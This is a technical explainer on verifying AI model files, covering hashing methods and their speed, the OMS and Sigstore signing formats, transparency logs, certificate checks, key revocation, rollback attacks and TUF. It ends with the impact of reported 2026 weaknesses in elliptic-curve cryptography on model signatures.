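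Lattice hashing adds the hashes of the blocks together, and their order doesn't affect the sum, so an attacker could rearrange the blocks unnoticed. *Sentry*, which implements both Merkle and lattice hashing for AI models, prevents this by hashing each block together with its position. Addition also makes it easier for an attacker to find a different set of blocks with the same sum, so a lattice digest normally has to be much longer than an ordinary one to be equally secure. Sentry's lattice digest is only 64 bytes long, the maximum for an ordinary BLAKE2 digest, so its Merkle mode looks safer.

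Both methods reduce the computation needed to update a hash, but only for someone who knows which blocks changed and trusts the stored digests of the rest. They suit a company that retrains a few layers of its own model, or a dataset that gains and loses entries. A deployer checking an unfamiliar copy still has to hash every block, though it can hash many at once.

### How long hashing takes

The developers of Sigstore's library timed it on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. They used SHA-256 with the shard method and averaged five runs. The sizes include every file in the repository.

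| Model | Size (GB) | Hashing (seconds) | Hashing and signing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 14 | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| Gemma 7B | 48 | 1.73 | 2.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 | 167 | 168 |
| Falcon 180B | 334 | 266 | 267 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 | 1,941 | 1,941 |

Signing adds less than a second at any model size, and checking a signature adds about six milliseconds to the hashing. The hashing time jumps between 48 and 263 gigabytes because the larger models don't fit in the machine's memory. For the smaller models, the operating system could supply files it had already read into memory, and the software hashed Gemma 7B at about 28 gigabytes per second. The larger models had to be read from disk, and the speed fell to about 1.6 gigabytes per second.

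A server that starts with nothing in memory would therefore hash Llama 3.1 8B at the disk-bound speed, which would take about 19 seconds instead of one. Even the 32 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B may be acceptable for a publisher that signs a release once, especially since saving files this large takes longer than hashing them. In the same tests, saving a one-terabyte file took 69 minutes and hashing it took 13. The delay is a bigger problem for a deployer that checks the model each time a server starts, although the deployer can do some of the hashing during the download.

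### Hashing on a graphics processor

Sentry, which Gan and Ghodsi of Purdue University presented at the computer security conference CCS in 2025, hashes the weights on the graphics processor that will run the model. Some servers copy weights from storage directly into that processor's memory, which they could not do if the main processor had to check the weights first. Hashing the weights after they arrive also catches changes made on the disk or during the transfer.

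Gan and Ghodsi compared model hashing on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics processor and a 64-core AMD Threadripper. The largest model they tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights. Hashing it sequentially on the AMD processor with a standard Python library took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. The graphics processor, using a Merkle tree, was up to 269 times as fast.

That record is for SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, the usual choice for model signatures, the speedup on the A6000 was at most 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. An A100, a data-centre GPU, reached a speedup of 52 times on GPT2-XL.

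The baseline also overstates the gain many deployers would see, because sequential hashing leaves most of a 64-core processor idle. Sigstore's library hashed the 14-gigabyte Gemma 2B in under a second by working on many shards at once. The two tests used different machines, so the comparison is inexact, but much of Sentry's advantage probably comes from hashing in parallel, which main processors can do too. The speedup also applies only to hashing, so it doesn't reduce the time a server takes to read weights from a slow disk.

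Memory is also a constraint, since the model already takes up much of what the graphics processor has. A model's layers are scattered through memory, and copying them into one continuous block before hashing took as much extra memory as the model itself. Hashing them in place took only 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL and was usually faster. A third version produces a separate digest for each layer, which helps a company show that it retrained some layers and left the others unchanged. This version was usually the slowest, particularly for a model with 932 small layers.

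In October 2025, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) presented a rival design from Intel. It also uses Merkle trees but aims to support graphics processors from several manufacturers, whereas Sentry runs only on NVIDIA's. The paper describes how to hash a model too big for the processor's memory by loading one piece at a time. According to the paper, the method cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, and a terabyte could take seconds under ideal conditions.

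The paper gives no benchmark results for these speeds. The terabyte estimate is based on the speed of the graphics processor's memory, about three terabytes per second. But the weights first have to reach that memory over a connection that the paper puts at 32 gigabytes per second, so the transfer alone would take about half a minute. The paper also lists hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a statement about which software it is running, as something for future Intel hardware.

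Its sample code also has a security gap. It reads the model file to hash it, then opens the file again to load it, so an attacker could swap the file in between. Spoczynski and Melara present their design as a way to close this kind of gap, but this code doesn't yet do so. Of the two designs, only Sentry has measurements to support its claims.

### Files that escape the check

Hashing can't detect changes to a file that the manifest leaves out. Some exclusions are nearly harmless. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to ignore the folder .git and the file .gitattributes, which the software that runs the model doesn't use, when they check a Granite model. It also tells them to make sure beforehand that nobody has added, removed or modified any files.

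An example in the Sigstore documentation also excludes README.md, the file that usually holds a model's description. Changing this file can't alter what the model does, but people follow the instructions in it. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter spread malware through instructions to run a script. An intruder could add similar instructions to a genuine model's README, and a signature that excludes the file would still be valid.

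Developers also have a good reason to want more exclusions. A tester may want to add a signed claim to a model's folder months after release, but if the manifest covers the whole folder, the new file makes the check fail. In December 2025, *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (ralphbean, 2025) proposed that the library ignore signature and claim files by default, recognising them by names such as those ending in ".sig". However, anyone can give a file such a name, so the exclusion is safe only if no program treats the file as part of the model. The project put the proposal on hold in April 2026, pending a more general rule for exclusions.

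Software that checks only the files on the list can find all three files from the example intact and miss a fourth that an intruder has added. Some programs automatically use certain optional files if they are present, so an added chat template could take effect without any change to the signed files. Sigstore's library guards against this by making a new manifest of the deployer's folder and comparing it in full with the signed one. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that hubs could also reject models containing files not listed in the signed manifest.

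The chat template is the important file that is easiest to miss. A GGUF model stores its template in the same file as the weights, so one digest covers both. A Safetensors model stores its template separately, and a publisher who signs only the large files leaves it unprotected. Sentry hashes the weights in memory but not the template or configuration. In either case, an intruder can edit the template and every digest will still match.

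Deployers often have legitimate reasons to edit the template, but the publisher's signature then no longer matches the folder. Excluding the template would remove the error, but it would also hide any later change by an intruder. It is safer for the deployer to check the original files, edit the template, and then create and sign a new manifest that includes the edited version.

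## Signing a model and identifying the signer

A manifest protects a model only if the deployer knows who made the manifest. The publisher therefore signs it and puts the signature in a small file beside the model, usually named model.sig. This file holds most of what the deployer needs to check the signature, but the deployer must learn from another source whose signature to expect.

### Inside an OMS signature file

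The core of an OMS file is an in-toto statement, which contains the manifest. In-toto is an open framework for signed statements about software. Each statement names its subjects (the things it is about) and has a predicate, which holds the information about them. For the three-file model in the previous section, the statement would contain the three file names and their digests.

Descriptions of the format differ on where the list of names and digests goes. Sigstore describes the pairs as the statement's subjects. Li (2025) writes in *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* that the checking software reads the list from the predicate, along with the hashing settings, and also compares one digest for the whole model. The difference doesn't affect security, because the signature covers the entire statement.

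The library wraps the statement in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), which holds the statement, a label for its type, and the signature. Red Hat explains that the envelope avoids having one file for the manifest and another for its signature. The publisher's software signs the label as well as the statement:

s = Sign(private key, H("DSSEv1" || length of label || label || length of statement || statement))

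If the signature didn't cover the label, an attacker could pass the same signed bytes to a program as a different kind of document. The lengths mark where each part ends. The software then encodes the statement as plain letters and digits. Anyone with the file can decode it and read the list, because the encoding is not encryption.

Finally, the library puts the envelope into a Sigstore bundle with the material needed to check the signature. Depending on how the publisher signed, this material is information about a public key, a chain of certificates, or a Sigstore certificate with its log entry. OMS uses this format even for signatures made without Sigstore's services.

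The Coalition for Secure AI compares this design with the alternatives. SPDX, an international standard for listing software components, could hold the manifest but has many functions that a signature doesn't need. PKCS#7 and COSE, two other formats for signed data, have more features than DSSE but are harder to implement. A separate signature file works with every model format, while storing the signature inside the model file would require developers to adapt each format, including new ones.

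### Four ways to sign

A publisher can sign with a bare key, which is a key pair without a certificate. The deployer needs the exact public key and has to get it from a source that an intruder at the hub can't change. A copy that arrives with the model is no use, because an intruder could alter the model, sign it with a new key, and replace the public key to match. Sigstore's library lets the publisher keep the private key in a hardware device that signs without releasing it. Bare keys work well between two teams in one company, who can easily exchange a public key in person.

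A self-signed certificate adds a name and a validity period to the key, but only the key's owner vouches for them. Anyone can make a certificate with the name "Meta" on it. The deployer therefore needs a trusted copy of the certificate beforehand, as with a bare key. Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

If the signer has a certificate from an authority, the deployer needs only the authority's own certificate, called the root, and the name of the expected signer. One root can then cover many publishers, or many keys belonging to one publisher. The authority may be public and serve any customer, or a company may run its own.

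NVIDIA runs its own certificate authority for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads for a particular job. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* tells users to download the root certificate from the company's skills repository on GitHub and give it to the checking software along with the skill and its OMS signature. The verification command doesn't name a signer, so it accepts any signing certificate that leads back to that root. This is reasonable when NVIDIA decides who gets such a certificate. With a public authority's root, the same command could accept a signature from any customer who had bought a suitable certificate. Users should keep their first copy of the root, since someone who took over the repository could replace the root along with any skills stored there.

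Sigstore ties signatures to login accounts, so publishers don't have to manage a long-lived key. Each certificate names the signer's email address or automated build process, and the identity provider that confirmed the login, such as Google or GitHub. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, illustrates the benefit of readable identities by contrasting "Alice signed for foo" with a statement that a key with a certain number signed for it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method as the default for every training pipeline.

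| Method | What the deployer needs beforehand | Whom the deployer trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The publisher's public key | The publisher, to keep the private key safe |
| Self-signed certificate | The publisher's certificate | The publisher, to keep the private key safe |
| Certificate from an authority | The authority's root certificate and the expected name | The publisher, and the authority to check names properly |
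| Sigstore | The expected account, its identity provider and Sigstore's root keys | The account's owner, the identity provider and Sigstore, with outsiders watching its logs |

Sigstore involves the most parties, but its public logs give the publisher a chance to notice a forgery. By contrast, a thief who copies a bare private key can sign models for years without leaving a public trace.

### Validating a certificate chain

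A certificate authority usually keeps its root key offline and uses it only to certify an intermediate key, with which it signs customers' certificates. Example Labs, a hypothetical publisher, might therefore ship its model with its own certificate and the intermediate authority's, since the deployer already has the root certificate.

The checking software starts with the publisher's certificate and works upwards. It verifies the signature on Example Labs' certificate with the intermediate authority's public key, and the signature on the intermediate certificate with the root's public key. If the publisher's certificate is number 1, every certificate i below the root has to pass this test:

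Verify(public key in certificate i + 1, H(contents of certificate i), signature on certificate i)

The software also checks that each certificate names the owner of the next one as its issuer, and that the next one allows its owner to issue certificates. Without the second check, Example Labs could use its ordinary certificate to issue a certificate in Meta's name. The publisher's certificate must also permit signing software or models, since authorities issue certificates for other purposes.

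The certificate chain has to end at a root that the deployer already trusts, because an attacker can invent a root, an intermediate authority and a publisher, and every signature in that chain will be valid.

Sigstore's *Spec*, which describes how its signing and checking software should work, requires every certificate in the chain to have been valid when the publisher signed. Suppose Example Labs' certificate runs from March 2026 to March 2027, but the intermediate certificate expires at the end of December 2026. A signature made in November 2026 passes, even if the deployer checks it in 2028. A signature made in February 2027 fails because the intermediate certificate has expired, even though Example Labs' own certificate is still valid.

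The software can't rely on the signing time the publisher reports, because someone who stole an expired key could enter an earlier date. Sigstore gets the time from a separate service.

### Signing with Sigstore, step by step

Suppose an engineer at Example Labs starts signing a model at 10:00. The software opens a browser, where she logs in with her GitHub account. GitHub returns an identity token, which is a short signed message. According to Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview*, the token contains her identity, its issuer and its expiry time.

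The software then generates a new key pair. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that the private key exists only in the computer's memory and that Sigstore never receives it. The software sends the public key and the identity token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. It also signs the request with the private key to prove that the engineer holds it.

Fulcio checks the token and prepares a certificate linking the public key to her account. It submits the certificate to a public certificate log, which returns a signed receipt. Fulcio then sends her the finished certificate with the receipt inside. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes, in this case until 10:10.

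At 10:01 the software signs the manifest. It sends the signature, the certificate and a digest of what it signed to a second public log, Rekor, which records signatures. Rekor verifies the signature, adds an entry, and returns the time and a proof that the entry is in the log. The software saves all this in the model's signature file and discards the private key.

A deployer can verify the signature years later because the recorded time, 10:01, falls within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. Someone who recovered the private key at noon would also need a false timestamp to use it. The publisher doesn't have to store a key, and the certificate expires so soon that nobody normally needs to revoke it.

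Rekor takes the time from its internal clock, which outsiders can't verify. Sigstore therefore recommends that signers also get a timestamp from an independent service. They may use only the service or only Rekor's log, but they need at least one so that the deployer has a source for the time.

An automated build system follows the same steps without a browser. GitHub Actions, GitLab, Google Cloud and Buildkite can confirm the identity of a program running on their machines. For a GitHub build, the certificate lists the repository, the build instructions file and the branch, so a deployer can require that a model came from a particular build process and reject one that an employee signed by hand.

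Logging also publicly and permanently links an account to a signature made at a certain time, which a company working on an unannounced model may not want. Sigstore lets signers skip the log for privacy, and Maruseac and colleagues list private Sigstore installations among the options that OMS supports. A private log doesn't expose the company's plans, but outsiders can't monitor it for forgeries.

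### How 30 hashes prove that an entry is in the log

Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree, the structure described in the previous section, and signs the root. To prove that an entry is present, it provides only the hashes that the deployer needs to calculate the root.

For example, take a log of eight entries with hashes h₁ to h₈. A deployer who wants to check the third entry computes h₃ itself. The log supplies three other hashes: h₄, the combined hash h₁₂ of the first two entries, and the combined hash h₅₆₇₈ of the last four. The deployer then calculates:

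h₃₄ = H(h₃ || h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ || h₃₄)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄ || h₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the root that the log signed, the entry is in the tree. To fake a proof for a missing entry, an attacker would have to find different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible.

Each step up the tree doubles the number of entries covered and requires one more hash, so a proof for a log of 2³⁰ entries (about 1.07 billion) needs 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash, the proof takes up 960 bytes. A list of all the entries' digests would take up about 34 gigabytes. Doubling the size of the log would add only 32 bytes to the proof. The proof is small enough to fit in a signature file, so the deployer can check it without an internet connection.

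### What the log detects and who must watch it

Sigstore's logs follow the design of Certificate Transparency, a system engineers created for websites after a breach in 2011. Intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for websites including Google's. Browsers trusted DigiNotar, so they accepted the certificates, and attackers used one to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google had no list of issued certificates where it could have found the false one.

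Certificate Transparency provides that list. Authorities submit the certificates they issue to public, append-only logs, and a website's owner can search the logs for certificates they never requested. The logs make it hard to use a false certificate in secret, though they don't stop an authority from issuing one.

Sigstore applies the idea to the certificates of people who sign software. Fulcio must log every certificate it issues, and checking software must reject any certificate that isn't in the log. Rekor does the same for signatures. If a thief logs in as the engineer from Example Labs and signs an altered model, the log will contain a signature she didn't make. It will also contain the signature of any employee who secretly signs a model in the company's name.

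Sigstore does not search the certificate log on publishers' behalf, however, so Example Labs has to check it for unexpected uses of its own accounts. If it checks once a week, a forged model could circulate for up to a week before anyone notices, and deployers who installed it in that time would already be affected.

Other observers, called monitors, need to watch the whole log because a dishonest operator could delete an entry, or show a deployer one version of the log and the publisher another. Monitors, which anyone can run, keep earlier signed roots, check that the old entries are still there, and compare roots with one another.

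Publishers should make sure that their monitoring covers model signatures. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes a free monitoring tool that searches for identities in only one type of Rekor entry, the default for ordinary files. Model signatures use DSSE, and *OCI Storage Encoding Format*, from the documentation of the build system Tekton, indicates that DSSE signatures have their own entry type. A publisher using a version of the tool with this limit could miss a forged model signature, though the thief's certificate would still appear in the certificate log.

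The *Threat Model* also works out what an attacker could do after taking over each part of the system:

- With one user's account, the attacker can sign anything that deployers trust that user to sign. Sigstore recommends a second login factor, but the login protocol has no way of telling it whether an account uses one.
- With an identity provider, the attacker can sign as any of that provider's users.
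- With Fulcio, the attacker can obtain a certificate in anyone's name.
- With Rekor, the attacker can falsify times, so that signatures made with expired certificates look valid, or deny that genuine signatures exist.

An attacker who controlled the root keys could impersonate all of Sigstore's services. Five people from different companies and universities hold these keys offline, and three of them must approve any change. An ordinary publisher would struggle to protect its own key this well. For most publishers, the weakest point will be the login account, because stealing a password or tricking an employee is much easier than breaking into Fulcio.

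### Checking the signature and the signer

To check a model signed with Sigstore, the deployer needs the model's folder, its signature file, and the expected account and identity provider. The procedure below combines Sigstore's general rules with the file comparison that OMS adds. If any step fails, the deployer rejects the model.

1. Load the public keys of Sigstore's authority and logs from a trusted source, never from the model's download.
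2. Read the certificate, signature, log entry and signed statement from the signature file.
3. Verify the signed time from the log or the timestamping service.
4. Validate the certificate chain for that time, and check the receipt showing that the certificate is in the certificate log.
5. Compare the account and identity provider in the certificate with the expected ones.
6. Verify the proof that the entry is in the signature log, and check that the entry contains the same signature and certificate and refers to the same statement.
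7. Verify the signature on the statement with the public key in the certificate.
8. Hash the model's files with the settings in the statement, and compare the result with the signed manifest. Reject the model if a file is missing, changed or added.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking the signer's identity before checking the files. This order saves time because the software can reject an unknown signer's signature before hashing the files, which is the slowest step.

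If the certificate comes from another authority, the deployer uses that authority's root in steps 1 and 4 and skips any Sigstore records that the publisher didn't create. If the publisher signed with a bare key, the deployer skips steps 3 to 6 and verifies the signature with the public key it already has. Having the right key then replaces the name check.

IBM gives a complete command for checking its Granite models, with Granite.Preview@ibm.com as the expected signer and IBM's own login service as the identity provider. The accompanying text spells the address in lower case. A case-sensitive comparison would treat the two spellings as different signers, so copying the address from the command is safer.

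The comparison in step 5 is easy to leave out because the other steps work without it. Suppose an attacker, Mallory, downloads a Granite model and adds a malicious instruction to its chat template. She makes a new manifest, signs it through Sigstore with her own Google account, and uploads the altered model and her signature file under a name that resembles IBM's.

Mallory's certificate is genuine, and she signed while it was valid. The log contains her entry, and the files match her manifest. Software that skips step 5 therefore correctly reports a valid signature, but that doesn't help a deployer who wanted IBM's model. If the software expects IBM's address, it finds Mallory's instead and rejects the model.

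Verification also depends on the identity provider, because each provider vouches only for its own logins. Li signed a model through GitHub and notes that the check fails if the user names Google as the provider. If software compared only the address, an attacker who persuaded a careless provider to confirm IBM's address could pass as IBM.

Sigstore's developers have tried to make it harder to verify a signature without checking who signed it. Their model-signing library has default settings for signing but none for verification, so the user has to specify the expected signer. To skip the identity check in Sigstore's Go library, a programmer has to choose an option with "unsafe" in its name.

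A loosely written rule can still accept the wrong signer. Sigstore's example for verifying a Java library called ristretto accepts any signer whose identity begins with the address of the library's GitHub repository, including the owner's name and a final slash. Without the slash, the rule would also accept a repository called ristretto-test from the same owner. If the rule only required "ristretto" to appear somewhere in the identity, anyone could pass by creating a repository with that name.

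The deployer also needs a reliable way to learn which identity should have signed the model. Sigstore's *OIDC Verification Cheat Sheet* suggests looking in the project's README, documentation or website. The README is a poor choice if it is stored beside the model on the hub, because an intruder there could change both. The publisher's own website is better, since the intruder would have to break into that as well. The deployer can then save the identity and use it to verify later releases.

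### Why not just publish a hash?

Signing can be useful even when a hub provides digests, because the hash that a user's software has recorded may have come from the wrong bytes. In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) reports repeatedly hearing from people who run software registries and build systems that signing is unnecessary because their connections are encrypted, the registry hashes each package, and the user's software records the hash it expects. Nesbitt concedes that a signature adds almost nothing visible when nothing goes wrong.

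The objection is right when Example Labs reads a model's digest to a hospital over the phone and the hospital wants exactly that version. Comparing digests then protects the files as well as a signature would. It protects the hospital even if someone later steals Example Labs' signing key, because any other model signed with that key would have a different digest.

Each new release has a new digest, so the hospital has to make another phone call or trust whatever digest appears on the hub. A deployer that uses 50 models with monthly updates would have to obtain 600 digests a year through a channel it trusts. With signatures, it has to learn each publisher's identity or public key only once, and can then check any number of releases, including copies from an unfamiliar mirror.

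Posting digests on the publisher's own website is better than leaving them on the hub, but anyone who broke into the website could approve a false model by changing a digest. The publisher can instead sign its models with a key kept on a separate device that the website's server can't reach. With Sigstore, a false signature also leaves a public record.

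## Lost keys, old versions and weakened cryptography

A model can pass every check in the previous section even though the publisher doesn't want anyone to run it. A thief may have signed it with the publisher's key, or the publisher may have signed it years ago and since replaced it because of a fault. Advances in mathematics could also let attackers forge signatures without stealing the key.

### A stolen long-lived key

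Some publishers keep their signing key on the build system so that it can sign releases automatically. Nesbitt points out that an intruder who takes over that system can sign anything, and every deployer's software will accept it.

Once Example Labs, the hypothetical publisher from the previous section, discovers that its key has been stolen, it has to revoke the key by telling deployers to stop trusting it. If the key has a certificate from an authority, the authority adds that certificate to a signed list of revoked ones. The deployer's software has to download this list. If the download fails, the software should reject the model, because otherwise a thief could get a forgery accepted by blocking the connection. Without a certificate, there is no authority to list the key as revoked, so Example Labs would have to contact every deployer itself.

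Revoking the key outright would also invalidate the good models signed with it. Trusted timestamps can separate them from the forgeries. A timestamping service takes the digest of a signature, adds the time from its own clock, and signs both:

timestamp = Sign(service's private key, H(signature) || time)

Suppose a thief copies Example Labs' signing key on 3 March and the company finds out on 20 March. The certificate authority revokes the certificate with effect from 3 March, and deployers accept only signatures timestamped before that date. They accept a model signed in January and reject a forgery made on 10 March. Without timestamps, they couldn't tell the two apart.

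Publishers often don't know exactly when a theft happened. If Example Labs guessed 12 March, the forgery from 10 March would remain valid. Choosing a date well before the likely theft and re-signing any genuine models released after that date is safer.

An expiry date limits the harm from an unnoticed key theft because the thief can't get a valid timestamp for new signatures after that date, but forgeries made before then still pass verification.

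Keeping the key in hardware makes it harder to copy. The model-signing library works with devices that follow PKCS #11, a standard interface for hardware that holds keys. An intruder on the connected computer can still use the device to sign a bad model, but only while the intrusion lasts. An attacker may also be able to extract the key from the hardware. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, estimates that doing this to a TPM, the security chip in many computers, costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars, which a determined attacker might well pay for the signing key of a popular model.

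### A hijacked login or build system

Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave no long-lived key to steal, but they don't stop an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account. If the attacker logs in as an Example Labs engineer at 03:00, Sigstore issues a genuine certificate that is valid until 03:10. A signature made at 03:01 remains valid for years, and the attacker can log in again whenever they need another certificate.

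Recovering the account prevents new forgeries but doesn't invalidate existing ones. Example Labs therefore has to publish the digests of the forged models, and deployers have to block those models.

The forged signature appears in Sigstore's public log, but Example Labs can recognise it only by comparing the log with its own list of releases.

An attacker inside the build system is harder to catch. If the attacker changes the weights just before the system signs a planned release, the log will show one signature, from the right build process, at the expected time. To detect the change, Example Labs would have to compare the digest in the log with one calculated earlier on a different machine.

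This kind of attack has already happened to ordinary software. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, an American software company, and inserted a backdoor into its network-management program. SolarWinds then signed the program and sent it to thousands of customers as a routine update, with a genuine signature they had no reason to doubt.

Nesbitt describes a possible defence using in-toto, the framework that OMS uses for its signed statements. The publisher can require two independent machines to build the program from the same source, and deployers reject the program unless the two results match. This would work for many conversion and packaging steps, but not for training a model, because two training runs practically never produce identical weights.

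The program that checks signatures can also be a weak point, since deployers have to download it. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) simulated a compromised software repository for 25 installation tools and found that only Go's tool checked signatures by default. Pip, the usual installer for the model-signing library, verified digests only after extra configuration. An intruder at the package index could therefore supply a version of the library that approves every model. Deployers can prevent this by specifying the library's expected digest in advance.

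### Serving an old version

Suppose version 2.0 of a model has a chat template that reveals users' private data, and Example Labs corrects it in version 2.1. In a rollback attack, an intruder at the hub replaces 2.1 with the complete files and original signature of 2.0. The signer is right, the log entry is genuine, and every file matches the manifest. In a freeze attack, the intruder keeps serving 2.0 so that deployers never learn of the update.

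*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* points out that a rule naming only the accepted signer lets through everything that signer has ever signed. An intruder could substitute a different model from the same publisher. A timestamp shows a model's age but not whether a newer version exists, and some deployers use old versions deliberately.

The Update Framework (TUF) was designed for this problem. It grew out of research in the late 2000s into the weaknesses of Linux software updaters. It divides the work of signing among four roles with separate keys:

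| Role | What it signs | Where the key is |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Offline |
| Targets | The names and digests of the files | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the lists | Separate from the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is current | Online |

To look for an update, the deployer's software downloads the timestamp file, then the snapshot it refers to, then the list of targets, and finally the model. At each step it checks the signatures and applies two further tests:

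new version number ≥ last version number seen

current time < expiry time

If the software has already seen snapshot 12, which led to model 2.1, it rejects snapshot 11, which led to model 2.0. The expiry date counters the freeze attack. If each timestamp file expires after a day, an intruder who keeps serving yesterday's file will soon cause an error.

An intruder who steals the online timestamp key can't add a model or change a digest, but can hide an update by signing fresh statements about the old snapshot until that snapshot expires. Publishers should therefore give snapshots a fairly short life too.

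Version numbers protect software only if it has a record of the latest ones. Many deployers start each new server from a blank disk, so it has no such record and would accept snapshot 11 if that snapshot hadn't expired. Deployers can avoid this by storing the latest version numbers centrally and giving them to every new server.

### Two keys out of three

TUF also lets a publisher require several people to approve a change. Example Labs could give root keys to Alice, Bob and Carol and set the threshold at two, so that deployers accept a new root file only if at least two of them have signed it. A thief who has only Alice's key can't change the root file. If Bob loses his key, Alice and Carol can still sign a new root file that replaces his key with Dan's.

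If a thief has a probability p of stealing each key, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least two of the three is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

When p is 1%, this comes to about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. The real benefit is smaller if the keys aren't independent, for instance because all three people keep them in the same office.

Deployers who check models through Sigstore already use TUF indirectly. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes using TUF to distribute a new log's public key. But this protects only the list of Sigstore's own keys, so deployers can't use it to check which version of a model is current.

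OMS provides some of the protections that TUF provides for files. Its manifest stops an intruder from mixing files from two versions, and a publisher who signs through Sigstore also gets a trusted timestamp. OMS doesn't indicate which version is newest or when to stop using an old one. It also doesn't require a second person to approve a release, though a deployer could insist on two signature files from different people.

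The deployer therefore has to decide which model and version it accepts, as well as which signer. *Cold-Start Model Delivery* proposes a rule for this in KServe, a system for running models, but leaves open how KServe should detect that a version is out of date. Pinning the digest of version 2.1 also prevents a rollback, as long as someone updates the pin when version 2.2 comes out.

### What a weaker signature algorithm would change

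Most model signatures use ECDSA, an algorithm based on elliptic curves. The private key is a very large number d, and the public key Q is the result of adding a fixed point G on the curve to itself d times:

Q = d × G

Calculating Q from d is easy, but recovering d from Q is extremely slow. On P-256, a widely used curve, the best publicly known method for ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine doing a trillion steps per second would need about ten billion billion years. If someone found a method that took 2⁸⁰ steps, a million such machines could do it in two weeks. An algorithm can therefore be much weaker than people believed and still be too expensive for most attackers to break.

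Someone who could calculate private keys could forge signatures as a key thief could, but for any publisher using that algorithm. Existing signatures would still verify, and the signed models wouldn't change. But a deployer receiving a model for the first time could no longer tell whether the publisher or a forger had signed it.

Sigstore's log would still provide some protection. A developer with the username Hayden-IO explains that a forger who recovered a signing key would have to put any new signature in the log, where the publisher could find it. This works only while the log's own signatures are secure. Otherwise, the forger could fake proof of an entry that the public log doesn't contain. Hayden-IO therefore proposes that the log add a second signature, using an algorithm designed to resist quantum computers.

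Hash functions rely on different mathematics from ECDSA, so a method for recovering ECDSA keys wouldn't help anyone build a second file with the same SHA-256 digest. A hospital that recorded a model's digest while it had good reason to trust the signature could keep checking its copies against that digest.

A weakness in the hash function could let an attacker make a malicious file with the same digest as a genuine one. The publisher's real signature would then be valid for both files, so the attacker could swap them without needing any key.

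### The December 2026 findings

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, backed the move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

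Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said in a joint statement that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the NIST standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

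Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to look for systems using these curves, but still allowed the larger P-384 curve and RSA, an older algorithm, as temporary measures. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because the agency had already recommended P-384 and RSA before the discoveries.

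Browser makers' behaviour supports Valsorda more strongly than the NSA's wording does. According to Garrett, Chrome will soon stop trusting website certificate authorities that use P-256 for their intermediate keys, while still accepting those that use 2,048-bit RSA, which was supposed to be weaker. But Chrome will continue to accept P-256 keys for individual websites, which would be odd if anyone could break them easily. Garrett concludes that P-256 is probably weaker than believed, by an unknown amount.

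This matters for models because P-256 is Sigstore's default. The findings justify preparing a replacement, but there is no public evidence that anyone can forge a model signature, and deployers have no reason to stop checking signatures in the meantime.

### What the signing tools support

Trail of Bits, a security company that worked on Sigstore, explains in *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) that most of the system's software originally used only ECDSA with P-256 and SHA-256, because its developers feared that offering a choice of algorithms would create security holes. Organisations running their own Sigstore services can now choose which signing algorithms to accept, including P-384, P-521, Ed25519 and RSA.

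The model-signing library has fewer options for publishers who supply their own keys. The code that Li quotes signs with ECDSA and picks a hash function to match the key's curve, so a publisher can use P-384 instead of P-256. The example in *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, which documents an older version, uses P-256. EQTY Lab's separate toolkit supports only P-256 for model signatures.

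The leading post-quantum replacement is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024. Sigstore (2025) added it to its data format so developers could experiment, but said its public services would wait for a well-tested version in the programming language Go. Trail of Bits has written a Go implementation. Red Hat engineer Kevin Conner (2026) still listed the timetable as an open question in a May presentation, *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*.

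An ML-DSA-65 signature takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with about 72 for ECDSA on P-256. That is nothing beside 16 gigabytes of weights, but Sigstore also has to store signatures and certificates in its logs. Conner built three prototypes to compare the costs, using the larger ML-DSA-87:

| Design | Signature file | Log entry | Works with existing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Sigstore | 6.5 KB | 1.7 KB | Yes |
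| Second signature on log records | 16.9 KB | 6.4 KB | Yes |
| Second signature in every certificate | 43.6 KB | 19.3 KB | Yes |
| One post-quantum signature per batch of certificates | 15.1 KB | About 0.5 KB per certificate | No |

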